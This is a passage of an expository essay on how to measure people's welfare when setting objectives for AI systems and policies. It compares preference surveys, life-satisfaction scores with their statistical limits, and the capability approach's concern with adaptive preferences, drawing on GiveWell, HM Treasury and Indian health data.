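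The respondents in IDinsight's *Measuring people's preferences* valued saving lives more highly than GiveWell did. They also put young children first, reversing GiveWell's order, and many gave a child's potential as a reason. If GiveWell had adopted their weights in full, the ranking of its top charities would have changed substantially.

There were good reasons not to do so. Only about 34% of respondents could say that a risk of 1 in 100 is larger than one of 2 in 1,000, although the willingness-to-pay results excluded people who showed no basic grasp of the arithmetic. In pilots, making a vaccine 30 times as effective only doubled what people would pay for it. Dividing the payment by the reduction in risk would then make a life worth one-fifteenth as much when the interviewer described the more effective vaccine.

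In the choices between programmes, about 38% of respondents always chose to save children, even against $10 million in cash transfers. The method depends on finding the point at which people switch, and these people never did, so the average depended heavily on how the researchers treated their answers. Some said that no amount of money could justify giving up the chance to save a life. They may sincerely hold that moral view, in which case no finite weight on cash can represent what they want, or they may have worried about sounding callous.

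GiveWell provisionally moved its weights towards saving lives and towards valuing deaths at different ages more equally, but this had little effect on its funding that year. According to a later account of its method, GiveWell did not believe the survey had captured credible preferences. GiveWell's *IDinsight — Updated Beneficiary Preference Research and Pilots (2025)* reports that its weights still rest partly on the survey, and that preventing a young child's death counts as much as 116 doublings of consumption. GiveWell gave IDinsight another $299,083 to review the research and try better methods. Refusals to trade remained a problem. IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power* reports that almost nobody would switch to an option with no access to contraception.

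### Comparing people who want different things

A model that selects households for aid has to compare different people, who may not want the same things. Equivalent income, which the economists Marc Fleurbaey and Koen Decancq helped develop, is one way to do this while respecting each person's preferences. It is the income that someone would find as good as her present situation if she had a reference level of everything else, such as perfect health.

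Suppose Ama earns $30,000 a year and has chronic pain, and would accept an income as low as $20,000 to be rid of the pain. Her equivalent income is $20,000. Ben earns $24,000 and has perfect health, so his equivalent income is also $24,000. Ama has more money, but by this measure Ben is better off.

The result can change with the reference level. If the reference level is chronic pain, Ama's equivalent income is $30,000. Ben minds pain less and would accept it with an income of $27,000, so the measure now ranks Ama as better off, even though neither person's preferences have changed. People's choices can't determine which reference level is right, so whoever designs the measure has to defend that decision separately.

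Decancq and Nys (2018), in *Non-parametric well-being comparisons*, examined how often two people's well-being can be ranked without choosing a reference level. They asked 2,260 people in the United States to choose between their actual combination of consumption and health and several imaginary ones, and used the answers to work out which combinations each person found equally good. They counted one person as better off than another only if the ranking held at every reference level. They could rank only about a fifth of all pairs this way, partly because a few choices reveal a person's preferences only roughly. With a less strict version of the rule, they could rank more than half.

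An aid agency can't leave most households unranked. A proxy means test ranks every household by predicted consumption, but it doesn't account for how much households care about anything else.

### Whether people know what they are choosing

To choose between options, people have to predict what each would be like, and they often predict badly. Someone picking a house may think about the extra bedroom and forget the hour's drive to work. Decancq and Nys cite studies in which people's preferences varied with their health, and people failed to predict what they would prefer in a different state of health. A healthy person who would pay almost anything to avoid a disability may be wrong about how much she would pay to be cured once she had it.

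People's present circumstances also affect their choices. *Better the devil you know* (Adler, Dolan and colleagues, 2021) asked 4,000 people in the UK and the US to trade happiness against physical health. Happier people were more likely to choose happy lives, and healthier people were more likely to choose healthy ones. A developer who uses healthy volunteers' choices to set the weight on health may therefore get the wrong weight for patients.

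Bad forecasts don't explain why so many people in the 2012 study chose the option they expected to make them less happy. Participants gave both the choice and the prediction, so any mistake about the job or the commute would have affected both answers. They could still have been wrong about the other things they wanted, as when a student gives up happiness for a sense of purpose and gets neither.

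One remedy is to let people try the options before choosing. A company could give users each of two feeds for a month, in random order, and then ask which they want to keep. This would bring them closer to being Mill's competent judges. It wouldn't work for choices that people can't undo, or for effects that take years to appear. It also wouldn't help people who have lowered their wants to fit poor options. This last objection matters most to those who put objective conditions first.

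Plant (2019) makes a more basic objection in *The measurement of wellbeing*. He argues that once people agree on what well-being is, which of two outcomes produces more of it is a question of fact, like which of two oddly shaped jars holds more water. On this view, people should measure the difference when they can rather than guess at it. This is persuasive if well-being is a feeling. But someone who thinks well-being consists in getting what one wants will reply that a preference isn't a guess about how much well-being an outcome produces, because it helps determine what should count as well-being.

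Even on the preference view, people have no special authority on what effects an option will have. A worker can say how much she values her friendships against her pay, but she may not know how a new schedule will affect either. A developer can use her choices to estimate how much she values each and measure the schedule's effects separately, which relies less on her ability to predict them.

### Hypothetical choices

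Nearly all the choices in these studies were hypothetical, and people may choose differently when they have to live with the result. Benjamin and colleagues reply that their weights depend only on relative values, which hypothetical questions seem to measure better than absolute values. They cite an experiment in which people overstated the total they would pay for a beef steak, but the extra amount they would pay for a better steak did not differ detectably between hypothetical and real purchases. This is somewhat reassuring, but people buy steaks often and know what they are getting, while they have no practice at trading points of family happiness for other things.

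Real choices aren't always better evidence. GiveWell notes that people in poor countries often pay little for preventive medicine, which seems to conflict with the high value that the survey respondents placed on life. But this may be because they underestimate how well the medicine works. Benjamin and colleagues add that temptation, social pressure and family bargaining can also distort real decisions. For example, a man who opens a feed every night may honestly say in the morning that he would rather not have it.

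Having to choose can also change what a person wants to choose. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* describes Norma, who would like someone else to give her all of a sum of money. If she has to decide herself, she feels responsible and splits the money equally. A planner who copied her choice would give her half, though she would prefer the planner to give her everything. The same problem could affect an AI system that learns from people's decisions and then makes those decisions for them. The paper proposes using self-reports to describe the state of mind that each option produces, and choices to find out which of those states people prefer.

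### Whose choices count

People who answer online surveys are often not the people a system affects. Compared with the US population, the Mechanical Turk participants were more likely to have a degree and be under 50, and less likely to be Black or Hispanic. Benjamin and colleagues found that average weights differed little between men and women or across income and education levels, which makes the unbalanced sample less worrying when estimating an American average. But the finding doesn't show that the weights would suit families in Ghana. GiveWell commissioned its survey because such evidence from poor countries was scarce.

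Weights differed much more between individuals within the same group than between groups. A developer could get the average right for nurses in their forties and still be wrong about many of them, and knowing their age or income would do little to fix this. The developer could instead estimate each person's weights from her own choices, but the main estimates came from 896 people who made about 640 choices each. Few users of a scheduling system would answer that many questions, so most would have to accept weights based largely on other people's choices.

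## The case for relying on life-satisfaction scores

A life-satisfaction survey replaces those hundreds of choices with one question. Each person decides what matters in her life, weighs it up and gives a number. On this view, the number is already her judgment of her own welfare, so if it rises from 6 to 7, nobody needs to ask her whether she is better off. Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being*, a draft on a psychology research blog, defends life satisfaction as a measure that lets people judge their lives by their own criteria, whereas measuring pleasant and unpleasant feelings means assuming that feelings are what counts.

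Supporters also think life-satisfaction scores leave less room for error than comparisons do. People have to remember last year to compare it with this one, and they have to predict how two options would turn out to choose between them. Rating their present life requires neither. A life-satisfaction question also doesn't mention what is being tested. Someone asked "Has this assistant improved your life?" will think about the assistant, probably more than on an ordinary day. If they are asked only about their life, researchers can work out the assistant's effect by comparing their score with those of people who don't have it. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing Guidance for Appraisal* (2021), which covers how British officials count well-being when they assess policies, lists this as an advantage of such surveys.

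### The question and the unit

Britain's statistics office asks about 300,000 people a year, "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?" They answer on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 10 (completely). Researchers often use the Cantril ladder for the same purpose. It runs from the worst possible life to the best.

To compare policies, economists convert the scores into well-being years, or WELLBYs. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction for one person for one year. HM Treasury values it at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range of £10,000 to £16,000. If a programme raises satisfaction by 0.2 points for two years, each participant gains 0.4 WELLBYs, worth £5,200. The value is the same for rich and poor. A lost point also counts as much as a gained one, but most of the people Cooper and colleagues surveyed thought a fall from 6 to 4 mattered more than a rise from 6 to 8.

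The unit is still part of British policy. Westminster Brief's *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance* (2026) reports that when an MP asked in June 2026 whether the guidance would change, the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, pointed to the 2021 document. She also said that February's new edition of the Treasury's main appraisal manual reaffirmed the importance of well-being.

### Evidence that the scores track people's lives

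Single ratings are noisy, as Lucas's figures showed, but combining several questions reduces the noise. The Satisfaction With Life Scale uses five. In the 1985 study that introduced it, according to Replication Index, people's scores on two occasions correlated at 0.82. Scores on the scale also correlated at 0.62 to 0.66 with the Cantril ladder, which is about as high as one could expect, since the ladder is a single question.

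Scores also differ with circumstances in ways that most people would predict. HM Treasury reports that people give low ratings for as long as they are out of work, and that people in stable partnerships give lastingly higher ones. In *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analyse more than 450,000 American answers to a Gallup survey from 2008 and 2009. With income and other circumstances held constant, divorced people stood about 0.2 rungs lower on the ladder, and people with a chronic illness about 0.3 lower.

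People reported much less stress on weekends, but their ladder scores differed from weekday scores by less than 0.01 of a rung, as they should if the ladder measures someone's whole life. Less reassuringly, people who had a headache the day before scored half a rung lower, more than twice the difference associated with divorce. People who often have headaches may have worse lives, or the previous day's pain may have affected how they rated a life that was otherwise fine.

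Lucas reported links between the scores and later behaviour, and HM Treasury cites research in which greater well-being improved people's health and productivity. Such links show that the scores contain real information, but not that they capture everything that matters to people.

Life-satisfaction scores agree less closely with feelings. In the Gallup data, the ladder's correlations with the previous day's emotions were all below 0.31, so each emotion accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in ladder scores. One day is a small sample of a person's life, which lowers the correlations. Still, they give anyone who thinks welfare consists in feeling good a reason to hesitate before using life satisfaction as a substitute. They matter less if welfare consists in a life going well by one's own standards, since a new parent or a doctoral student can be tired and anxious and still rate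 her life highly.

### Income, satisfaction and feelings

Researchers have tested the difference between ladder scores and reported emotions most thoroughly for income. Kahneman and Deaton asked people to answer yes or no to whether they had felt various emotions during much of the previous day. Up to about $75,000 a year, people with higher incomes were more likely to report happiness, enjoyment and smiling, and less likely to report worry, sadness and stress. Above that income, these reports levelled off, but ladder scores kept rising. People with more than $120,000 averaged 0.23 rungs above those with $90,000 to $120,000, who averaged 0.23 rungs above the next group down.

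Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt right then, on a continuous scale from very bad to very good. They gave 1,725,994 answers. Average feeling rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was almost identical below $80,000 (0.109) and above it (0.110). Life satisfaction also rose with income, and its correlation with log income was stronger, at 0.17 compared with 0.09 for feelings.

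The two results looked incompatible, so Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalysed the phone data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. They found a plateau only among the least happy 15% to 20% of people (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023, *Income and emotional well-being*). At the 15th percentile of happiness, the slope was 1.90 up to $100,000 and 0.34 above it, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Near the middle the slope was roughly constant, and among the happiest people it became steeper. The older survey had missed this because it had in effect measured unhappiness. Nearly everyone with a good income answered yes to its questions about happiness, so it could not register any greater happiness.

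Developers could make the same mistake. If they asked users a yes-or-no question about whether they are satisfied, they would see no benefit once most users said yes, even if those users' lives kept improving. An average can also hide that a system helps contented users but does nothing for miserable ones.

These are all comparisons between richer and poorer people, so they don't prove that money caused the difference. The phone users were volunteers, not a representative sample, though their incomes resembled those of the population. Some evidence conflicts with these findings. *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of American time-use data and a German panel in which income had no relationship with daily happiness. However, *Economic development and emotional well-being*, which covers 33 European countries, links economic development to both satisfaction and everyday feelings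 when the survey offers graded answers. The link between individuals' income and life satisfaction is well established, although national averages of satisfaction have sometimes stayed flat while economies grew.

### How small the effects are

The link is also weak. Killingsworth and colleagues found that median happiness differed by only about 5 points out of 100 between households on $15,000 and households on $250,000. Life satisfaction rises only slightly more with income. In the Gallup data, roughly four times the income was associated with a score 0.64 rungs higher. That is 0.64/ln 4 = 0.46 rungs per unit of log income, close to the 0.4 that Kaiser and Prati give as typical. At 0.4, a one-point difference corresponds to about 12 times the income, as between a household on $30,000 and one on about $365,000.

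Few AI systems will increase anyone's life satisfaction as much as a twelvefold raise in income would. The table shows how many people a randomised trial would need to detect smaller effects, if scores have a standard deviation of 2 points and the developer wants an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. Each group then needs about 15.7 × 2²/d² people, where d is the effect in points.

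| Effect on life satisfaction | Rise in income that goes with it | People needed in each group | Treasury value per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 250% | 250 | £6,500 |
| 0.1 points | 28% | 6,300 | £1,300 |
| 0.05 points | 13% | 25,000 | £650 |
| 0.01 points | 2.5% | 630,000 | £130 |

If the developer also records everyone's score before the trial, and the two scores correlate at about 0.6, the required sample sizes fall by roughly a third, but they are still far larger than those of most trials. With 500 people in each group, the margin of error is about a quarter of a point, so a trial that found no effect could not rule out a harm that the Treasury would value at £3,200 per user per year.

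A 0.01-point effect on life satisfaction across 100 million users would add up to a million well-being years annually, worth £13 billion at HM Treasury's rate, though no user would notice it. Only the largest platforms could detect it, and they would need far more survey answers than they usually collect. Even then, a slight difference in who answered could account for the whole result. The Treasury places almost no confidence in very small trials of trivial interventions with noisy measures, and warns that life-satisfaction scores are unlikely to reflect marginal changes. For something as brief as a trip to the cinema, it suggests measuring feelings at the time. A developer could likewise use life satisfaction to look for large benefits and harms from months of use, and a more sensitive measure to choose between two versions of a feed.

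The money values are even less certain than the scores. At a coefficient of 0.4, small raises increase the satisfaction of someone on £30,000 at a rate of one point per £75,000, nearly six times the official £13,000. HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* uses a different method. It derives the lower end of its range from the value the government already puts on a year of good health, and the upper end from research on what people would pay for more satisfaction. Whether an AI system's benefits exceed its costs could depend on which figure the developer uses.

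### Whether the steps are equal

Anyone who averages life-satisfaction scores or subtracts one from another makes three assumptions. The steps on the scale must be equal, so that going from 3 to 4 is as big an improvement as going from 7 to 8. Different people must mean the same thing by the same number, and each person must keep meaning the same thing by it over time. Fabian, Kaiser and colleagues (2024) set out to test these assumptions in *Evidence against the simple validity of life satisfaction scales*.

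If the steps on a life-satisfaction scale represent unequal amounts of well-being, that can change which of two systems comes out ahead. Suppose half the users of feed A rate their lives at 4 and half at 10, while everyone on feed B gives a 6. Feed A has the higher average rating, 7 to 6. But suppose going from 4 to 6 adds 6 units of well-being and going from 6 to 10 adds only 4. Compared with B's users, half of A's users are then 6 units worse off and half are 4 units better off, so feed B has the higher average well-being even though the ratings are the same.

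Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, show that the problem is very general. Each answer covers a range of feelings, and as Bond told Purdue University (2019), people within one category may differ in intensity in ways the survey can't measure. The usual remedy is to assume that well-being in each group follows a bell curve, and to estimate the curve's mean μ and standard deviation σ from the share of people who gave each answer. But nothing in the answers shows that the bell curve's units are the right ones. If true well-being is e^(cX) instead of X, where c sets how strongly the scale stretches at the top, the group's average becomes

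exp(cμ + c²σ²/2)

which depends on the spread as well as the mean. Take group A with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1, and group B with μ = 0.4 and σ = 1.2. A has the higher mean. With c = 1, though, A's average is e^1.00 = 2.7 and B's is e^1.12 = 3.1, so B is now ahead. If the group with the higher mean also has the wider spread, a stretch at the bottom of the scale reverses the order instead. Only when the two spreads are exactly equal is the ranking safe from this kind of reversal.

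Bond and Lang applied this to nine well-known findings, including the effects of marriage, children and disability on happiness. According to *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales*, their companion empirical paper, none of the nine followed from the answers without some assumption about how happiness is distributed. One concerned Moving to Opportunity, an American programme that helped poor families move to better-off neighbourhoods. In an earlier draft, Bond and Lang noted that whether the programme made these families happier depended on whether happiness followed a bell curve or the stretched version of one.

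This proves only that some stretch of the scale will reverse the result, and that stretch may not be believable. In the example above, B overtakes A once c exceeds 0.45, which is mild. If the means had differed by 0.5 and the standard deviations had been 1 and 1.05, c would have to exceed 9.8, and someone one standard deviation happier than average would have about 17,000 times the well-being of the average person, which is too large a gap to take seriously. Fabian and colleagues cite work by Kaiser and Maarten Vendrik in which some results in the field could not be reversed. A developer can therefore report how uneven the scale's steps would have to be to overturn a result, and readers can decide whether people plausibly use the scale that way.

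Fabian and colleagues show that methods using only the order of the answers make assumptions closely related to treating the steps as equal. The two approaches are therefore less independent than they seemed, which weakens another defence of the scores. That defence rests on an influential 2004 study, which many economists thought had settled the matter by finding that the choice between the approaches made little difference to the results.

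Their team also interviewed a varied group of UK residents for 30 to 60 minutes each about how they had arrived at their ratings, then showed them drawings of different ways satisfaction might increase along the scale. About nine in ten recognised their own approach in one of the drawings, but few picked equal steps. Some said the last points were the hardest to gain, while others thought a small improvement would raise their score but only a catastrophe would lower it. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 23 psychology students in Germany, the answers were just as varied. However, some of the UK participants found the question difficult, and people can invent a rule when an interviewer asks for one. The answers are therefore good evidence that equal steps can't be taken for granted, but they don't reliably show how unequal the steps are.

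### Whether people and times are comparable

Many participants treated 8 as the top of the scale. They said that life could always be better, even when they couldn't think of anything that would improve it. A 60-year-old woman gave her life a 10 because she had good people around her, a pleasant place to live and enough money. Others described much the same life but gave it an 8. Fabian and colleagues concluded that the people who gave an 8 were no less satisfied and were only scoring more strictly.

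Average life satisfaction in the UK was about 7.5 out of 10 in 2019, so many users have little room to report an improvement. An AI system that improved contented people's lives could appear to have no effect, while one for unhappy people would look more effective partly because their scores have more room to rise.

Participants also had different periods in mind. In the interviews, 38% considered their life at present and 12% their whole life, while the rest considered anything from a few days to a few decades. Some older people said they would have given a lower number for the present alone, because their health was failing or their friends were dying. A company comparing older and younger users could mistake a difference in the periods they considered for a difference in welfare.

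The interviews also produced evidence in favour of the scores. People with better lives generally gave higher numbers and sensible reasons for them, and recent events and passing emotions had less influence than the researchers expected. A later version of the study, *What Cognitive Interviews Reveal about Life Satisfaction Measurement*, puts the number of participants at 100 and reports that the interviews confirm earlier evidence of validity but also show systematic violations of all three assumptions. The researchers recruited participants through personal networks and aimed for variety, so the percentages don't show how common each habit is in Britain.

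The best recent evidence for comparability comes from *Life satisfaction around the world* (2025), by Viren Swami and colleagues, which tested the five-question scale on a much larger sample of almost 57,000 people in 65 countries, according to Open Forum's *Quantifying ‘life satisfaction’*. The scale largely measured the same single thing across nations, languages, ages and genders, which is a reason to think that people understand the questions in similar ways. This doesn't rule out some groups marking more strictly than others, because a group that marked every question one point lower could show the same correlations between its answers. The result also applies to the five questions together, not to the single question that governments and companies tend to use.

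For many purposes, a developer can get around the problem by randomising who gets the new feed. Both groups should then have about the same mix of people who rate their lives strictly or generously, and of people who think of today or of their whole lives. These differences add noise but don't favour either feed. However, randomising doesn't make the steps on the scale equal, and it doesn't help with comparing particular people. For example, a government that gave aid to whoever reported the lowest satisfaction would pass over poor families who rate their lives generously.

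Randomising also doesn't help if the system changes what its users mean by a number. One participant in the interviews had severe long COVID and rated her life at 7. She thought she would have said 7 or 8 in 2019, when she regularly ran half marathons. Now a 10 meant being able to run one at all. She called her two scales "totally different" and had no doubt that her life had been better before, yet subtracting her scores would show little or no loss. Hers was the only clear case, because few participants had recently had a shock that large. A single case can't show how often this happens.

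Lang would stop relying on happiness scales because of their weaknesses. He told Medical Xpress (2019) that governments should look beyond GDP to indicators such as suicide, longevity, illness and environmental damage. These indicators don't depend on how people interpret the points on a scale.

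## The case for giving objective conditions the last word

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum would want the indicators Lang recommends even if everyone used a happiness scale the same way. They think a malnourished woman is badly off whether or not she minds.

This view is known as the capability approach, and an early source is Sen's Stanford lecture *Equality of What?* (1979). Its supporters judge how well off people are by their functionings and capabilities. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach*, a functioning is something a person has achieved, such as being well nourished, and a capability is the real opportunity to achieve it. Income measures neither, because people differ in what they can do with it. A man who uses a wheelchair may have to spend more than his neighbour to get to work, but if their total consumption is the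 same, a proxy means test that predicted it perfectly would treat them as equally well off.

*Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen, 1987) gives examples of objective conditions that include being well nourished, avoiding preventable illness and early death, reading and writing, taking part in community life and appearing in public without shame. The ability to be happy can also be on the list, but only as one item among several. On this view, a welfare objective passes the test if it tracks such conditions, even when the people affected see no improvement.

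### How people come to want less

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which are wants or judgments that people lower to fit poor options. According to Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development*, Elster meant a process that people neither control nor notice and that usually reverses when their options change. Sen's cases also include people who never wanted what they lack. For example, a girl who grows up hearing that school is for boys may never want to go.

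The argument against testing a welfare objective by such people's ratings has four steps:

1. People who have long gone without something come to expect less of it.
2. People rate their lives partly by whether they get what they expect, so lower expectations raise their ratings.
3. Their ratings therefore understate how deprived they are.
4. An objective that matches those ratings will understate it too, so the match can't validate the objective.

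The first two steps are psychological claims that researchers can test. The third also needs the philosophical assumption that deprivation is bad for people who don't feel it. Someone who thinks welfare is a feeling will reply that a contented woman's rating leaves nothing out. Nussbaum answers that even a reliable way of adapting people to a very low standard of living would not settle whether they were living as they should. Her answer is harder to dismiss when the rating is an AI system's target, since the system could raise the rating by persuading people to expect less.

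But lowering one's hopes isn't always bad. As a child, Nussbaum wanted to be the best opera singer in the world, and she thinks most people are better off for giving up such ambitions. She argues that Elster can't distinguish giving them up from a serf's acceptance of serfdom without an account of what people have a right to. The fable therefore can't establish a list of objective goods, because one already needs such a list to decide which lowered hopes are a problem.

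### Sen's evidence from India

In 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, the All-India Institute of Hygiene and Public Health surveyed an area near Calcutta. It found that 45.6% of widowers described their health as "ill" or "indifferent", compared with only 2.5% of widows. No widows chose "indifferent", the more subjective answer. Nussbaum, who reports these figures from Sen's work, adds that widows in India tend to be particularly deprived of health and nutrition.

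The gap is large, but resignation may not explain all of it. Nussbaum compares the widows' answers with the situation of widows in general, not with medical examinations of the same women. The widows may have been younger than the widowers, or relatives may have answered for them. The famine may also have killed the frailest. Nussbaum notes that people used to being looked after can become unusually discontented when the care stops, so part of the gap may come from widowers who missed their wives' care.

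Sen's other example compares Indian states. *Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) quotes a 2002 article in which he observed that people in Kerala had the longest lives and highest literacy in India, but also reported by far the most illness. People in Bihar, where lives were short and medical facilities very poor, reported the least. For the same diseases, Americans reported even higher rates than Keralans. Sen's explanation was that people with more schooling and better medical care are better at recognising their own illnesses.

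The pattern has lasted for decades. In the national survey of 1973–74, the rate of new illness in rural Kerala was almost twice the national average, and Kerala still had the highest rate of reported illness in 2014. Rural Bihar's rate was among the five lowest of 16 states both times. An AI system that sent doctors wherever people reported the most illness would have favoured Kerala, the state where people lived longest.

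Age explains some of this, since a state where people live longer will have more old people. In an earlier study of Kerala that Srinivasan and colleagues cite, the odds of reporting an illness were about four times as high for people over 60 as for younger adults. Among people who reported being ill, those in Bihar and the other poor northern states had been ill the longest, while those in Kerala had some of the shortest spells. People in the poor states may have ignored minor complaints, as Sen's explanation would predict, or they may have waited longer for treatment.

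Comparisons within India fit his explanation less well. If deprivation stopped people from noticing illness, those with the least education should report the least illness. *Are Self-Reports of Health and Morbidities in Developing Countries Misleading?* (Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues, 2009) tested this and found the opposite. Srinivasan and colleagues report that, in that study, people with no schooling were about 2.5 times as likely as those with post-secondary education to say they had been sick in the past 15 days. Their own analysis of the 2014 survey found a difference in the same direction.

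This doesn't show that poor people report all their illnesses. Suppose 40% of people without schooling are ill and half of them say so, while 10% of graduates are ill and all of them say so. People without schooling would then report illness at twice the rate of graduates, even though half of those who are ill don't report it. To measure how much illness goes unreported, researchers need to compare each person's report with a medical test of the same person.

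*The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India* (Onur and Velamuri, 2018) uses both kinds of measure for more than 1,100 people aged 45 to 85 in four states. In 2010, interviewers asked them about high blood pressure and then measured their blood pressure.

| State | Reported high blood pressure | Measured high blood pressure | Share of measured cases that went unreported |
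|---|---|---|---|
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |
| Punjab | 20% | 54% | 75% |
| Karnataka | 16% | 41% | 74% |
| Rajasthan | 3% | 47% | 94% |

People in Rajasthan reported high blood pressure far less often than people in Kerala, even though it was more common in Rajasthan. Kerala's reported and measured rates matched only because two kinds of error cancelled out. More than half of the people there with high readings did not report the condition, while 28% of those with normal readings did, perhaps in some cases because medicine had lowered their blood pressure.

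These figures are better evidence of poor access to doctors than of lowered expectations. The interviewers asked whether a health professional had ever *told* the person that they had high blood pressure, which often has no symptoms. A man who had never seen a doctor would truthfully answer "no", however much he expected from life. Underreporting happens in rich countries too. In a Canadian study that Onur and Velamuri cite, more than half the people with each of 13 kinds of illness did not report it.

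Sen accepted that doctors affect people's answers about their health, because regular medical care makes people more aware of illness as well as reducing it (*Objectivity and Position*, 1992, quoted by Srinivasan and colleagues). In *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly* (2010), Chen and Mahal give more direct evidence that people's standards differ. They compared older people's ratings of their health with objective signs of disability and illness, and found that women's perceptions of their health depended significantly on where in India they lived.

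The Indian evidence therefore gives more support to Sen's practical advice not to measure health by self-reports alone than to the claim that deprived people have lowered their expectations. Better questions would reduce some of the errors. India's surveys in the 1950s counted people as ill if, for instance, they had spent at least a day in bed or couldn't do their usual activities. Later surveys counted anyone who felt unwell, which lets differences in expectations affect the answers more.

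### Whether comparisons have the same fault

All of this evidence concerns reports of people's present condition. A judgment of whether life has improved works differently. Suppose a woman rates her water supply by c − e, where c is how good the water is and e is how good she expects it to be. At first both are 2, so she rates it at 0. Then a pipe raises c to 5, but she also learns what other villages have, and e rises to 7. Her rating falls to −2 although her water is better. When she compares the two years, however, she applies her present expectation to both:

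(5 − 7) − (2 − 7) = 5 − 2 = 3

If she remembers the old water accurately and judges both years by the same standard, her expectation cancels out, leaving only the improvement in the water.

Nussbaum describes something similar in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, in southern India. The women she met were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water, but had not considered their conditions unhealthy. After a government programme to raise awareness, they washed more often, kept flies off their food and protested to officials about what they still lacked. They had become much more discontented, so a satisfaction survey might have made the programme look like a failure. Yet when Nussbaum asked about the biggest change, they said "We are cleaner now", and they would not have chosen to go back.

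The women answered a visitor almost in chorus, just after the programme had taught them to value cleanliness. Their answer is still evidence that people who were content with bad conditions can recognise an improvement once they have had it, which counts against a sweeping version of Sen's argument.

Comparisons do fail if people have come to care less about something, not only to expect less of it. If the woman's rating is w(c − e), where w is how much she cares, her comparison comes to w(5 − 2), which is zero when w is zero, however large the improvement. Nussbaum tells of Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln where women did heavier work than men for less pay and had no chance of promotion. Jayamma didn't think this was wrong. If the owner had equalised the wages, she would surely have noticed the money, but she might not have counted equal treatment as a gain in itself.

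People also can't compare their life with one they have never had. The women in Andhra Pradesh had always lived without electricity, teachers or buses, so asking whether life was better than last year would not have revealed what they lacked. Someone would have had to describe the alternative or show it to them. Lila Datania, a vegetable seller in Ahmedabad who made videos for other poor women, said women who saw others like themselves employed as health workers concluded they could learn the job too. A survey could also ask women in a village that already has electricity. They have lived with and without it, so they meet Mill's main condition for a competent judge.

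People may not understand a question about their welfare as the researcher intends. Sen discusses the observation that many rural Indian women, if asked about their own welfare, would find the question unintelligible or answer for their family. A woman who answers for her family might truthfully say "better" in a year when her sons ate more and she ate less, so it would be safer to ask what each person ate.

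A person's own comparison is the better test of a change that she has lived through and can notice, such as clean water or a regular pension. Sen would also trust her about pain, since a headache is part of the illness and not just a symptom of it. Objective measures are better when a condition has no symptoms, when she has never known an alternative, or when others have taught her that she has no claim to something. Only objective measures can count people who have died, because surveys reach only the living. Sen calculated in 1987 that India would have had about 30 million more women if it had had as many women per man as Africa.

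### When acceptance is a bargain

A woman who puts up with bad conditions may know exactly how bad they are. Sen's own account of the household shows how this can happen. Suppose a couple have 10 units of well-being to share if they stay together, but if they part he will have 4 and she will have 1. The mathematician John Nash proposed a solution that maximises the product of their gains over parting:

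(h − 4)(w − 1), with h + w = 10

Each then gains 2.5, so he gets 6.5 and she gets 3.5. If she had a job that would leave her with 4 after a separation, they would each get 5. She can accept 3.5 while knowing that the division is unfair, because she would get only 1 if they separated.

Sen thinks Nash's model leaves too much out. He argues that a woman who gives her own well-being little weight will end up with an even worse deal. But someone who saw only that she accepted her share couldn't tell whether she had lowered her expectations or had nowhere else to go.

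Ingrid Robeyns explains in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* that the philosopher Serene Khader calls a preference adaptive only if it conflicts with the person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and would probably not have arisen in better ones. Khader warns against three mistakes in identifying such preferences: blaming a woman's psychology for limits that her circumstances impose, overlooking that she is giving up one good to get another, and failing to recognise a good life because it belongs to another culture or class.

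The evidence for widespread adaptation is open to the same doubts. Robeyns cites an analysis by Tania Burchardt of people born in Britain in 1970. Among 16-year-olds who could have stayed in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced who did. This may well be an injustice, as Burchardt says, but a teenager who leaves school because her family needs her wages may value education as much as anyone. Robeyns regards adaptive preferences as real, but quotes David Clark's conclusion that the available evidence gives the argument "only limited support".

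An interviewer can at least try to distinguish the two by asking the woman in private what she would do if she could support herself. A woman who says she would leave has made a bargain, whereas one who can't see why anyone would leave may have adapted. Privacy matters because, as Nussbaum observes, oppressed women often tell people they trust something different from what they say in front of their oppressors. Vasanti, one of Nussbaum's examples, stayed for years in an abusive marriage but had wanted the violence to end all along. It would have been a mistake to treat her staying as evidence of contentment, or to dismiss her judgment because of it.

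### The cost of overruling people

Nussbaum takes the charge of paternalism seriously. In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), she admits that her list of central capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted for themselves. Her main answer is that governments should guarantee these opportunities and leave people free not to use them, just as someone with plenty of food may still fast. But Robeyns points out that a woman who has learned that an opportunity isn't for her may turn it down for the same reasons that made people distrust her preferences.

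Leaving people free to refuse also doesn't help a developer decide whether an objective is right. If a company treats poor users' comparisons as confirmation when they agree with its objective and dismisses them as adaptation whenever they disagree, nothing those users say can count against the objective. The most deprived users would also lose their say first, because people most readily suspect their judgments. A company that wants to discount an answer should therefore have evidence of adaptation other than the disagreement itself, such as signs that the person has never known an alternative.

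Overruling people can also leave them worse off by their own standards and everyone else's. A system that counted low-paid work as a harm might steer a mother away from the only job close enough for her to collect her children from school. The system's designers may not know about the school run, but she does. If the problem is that her options are poor, taking away the best one doesn't improve the others.

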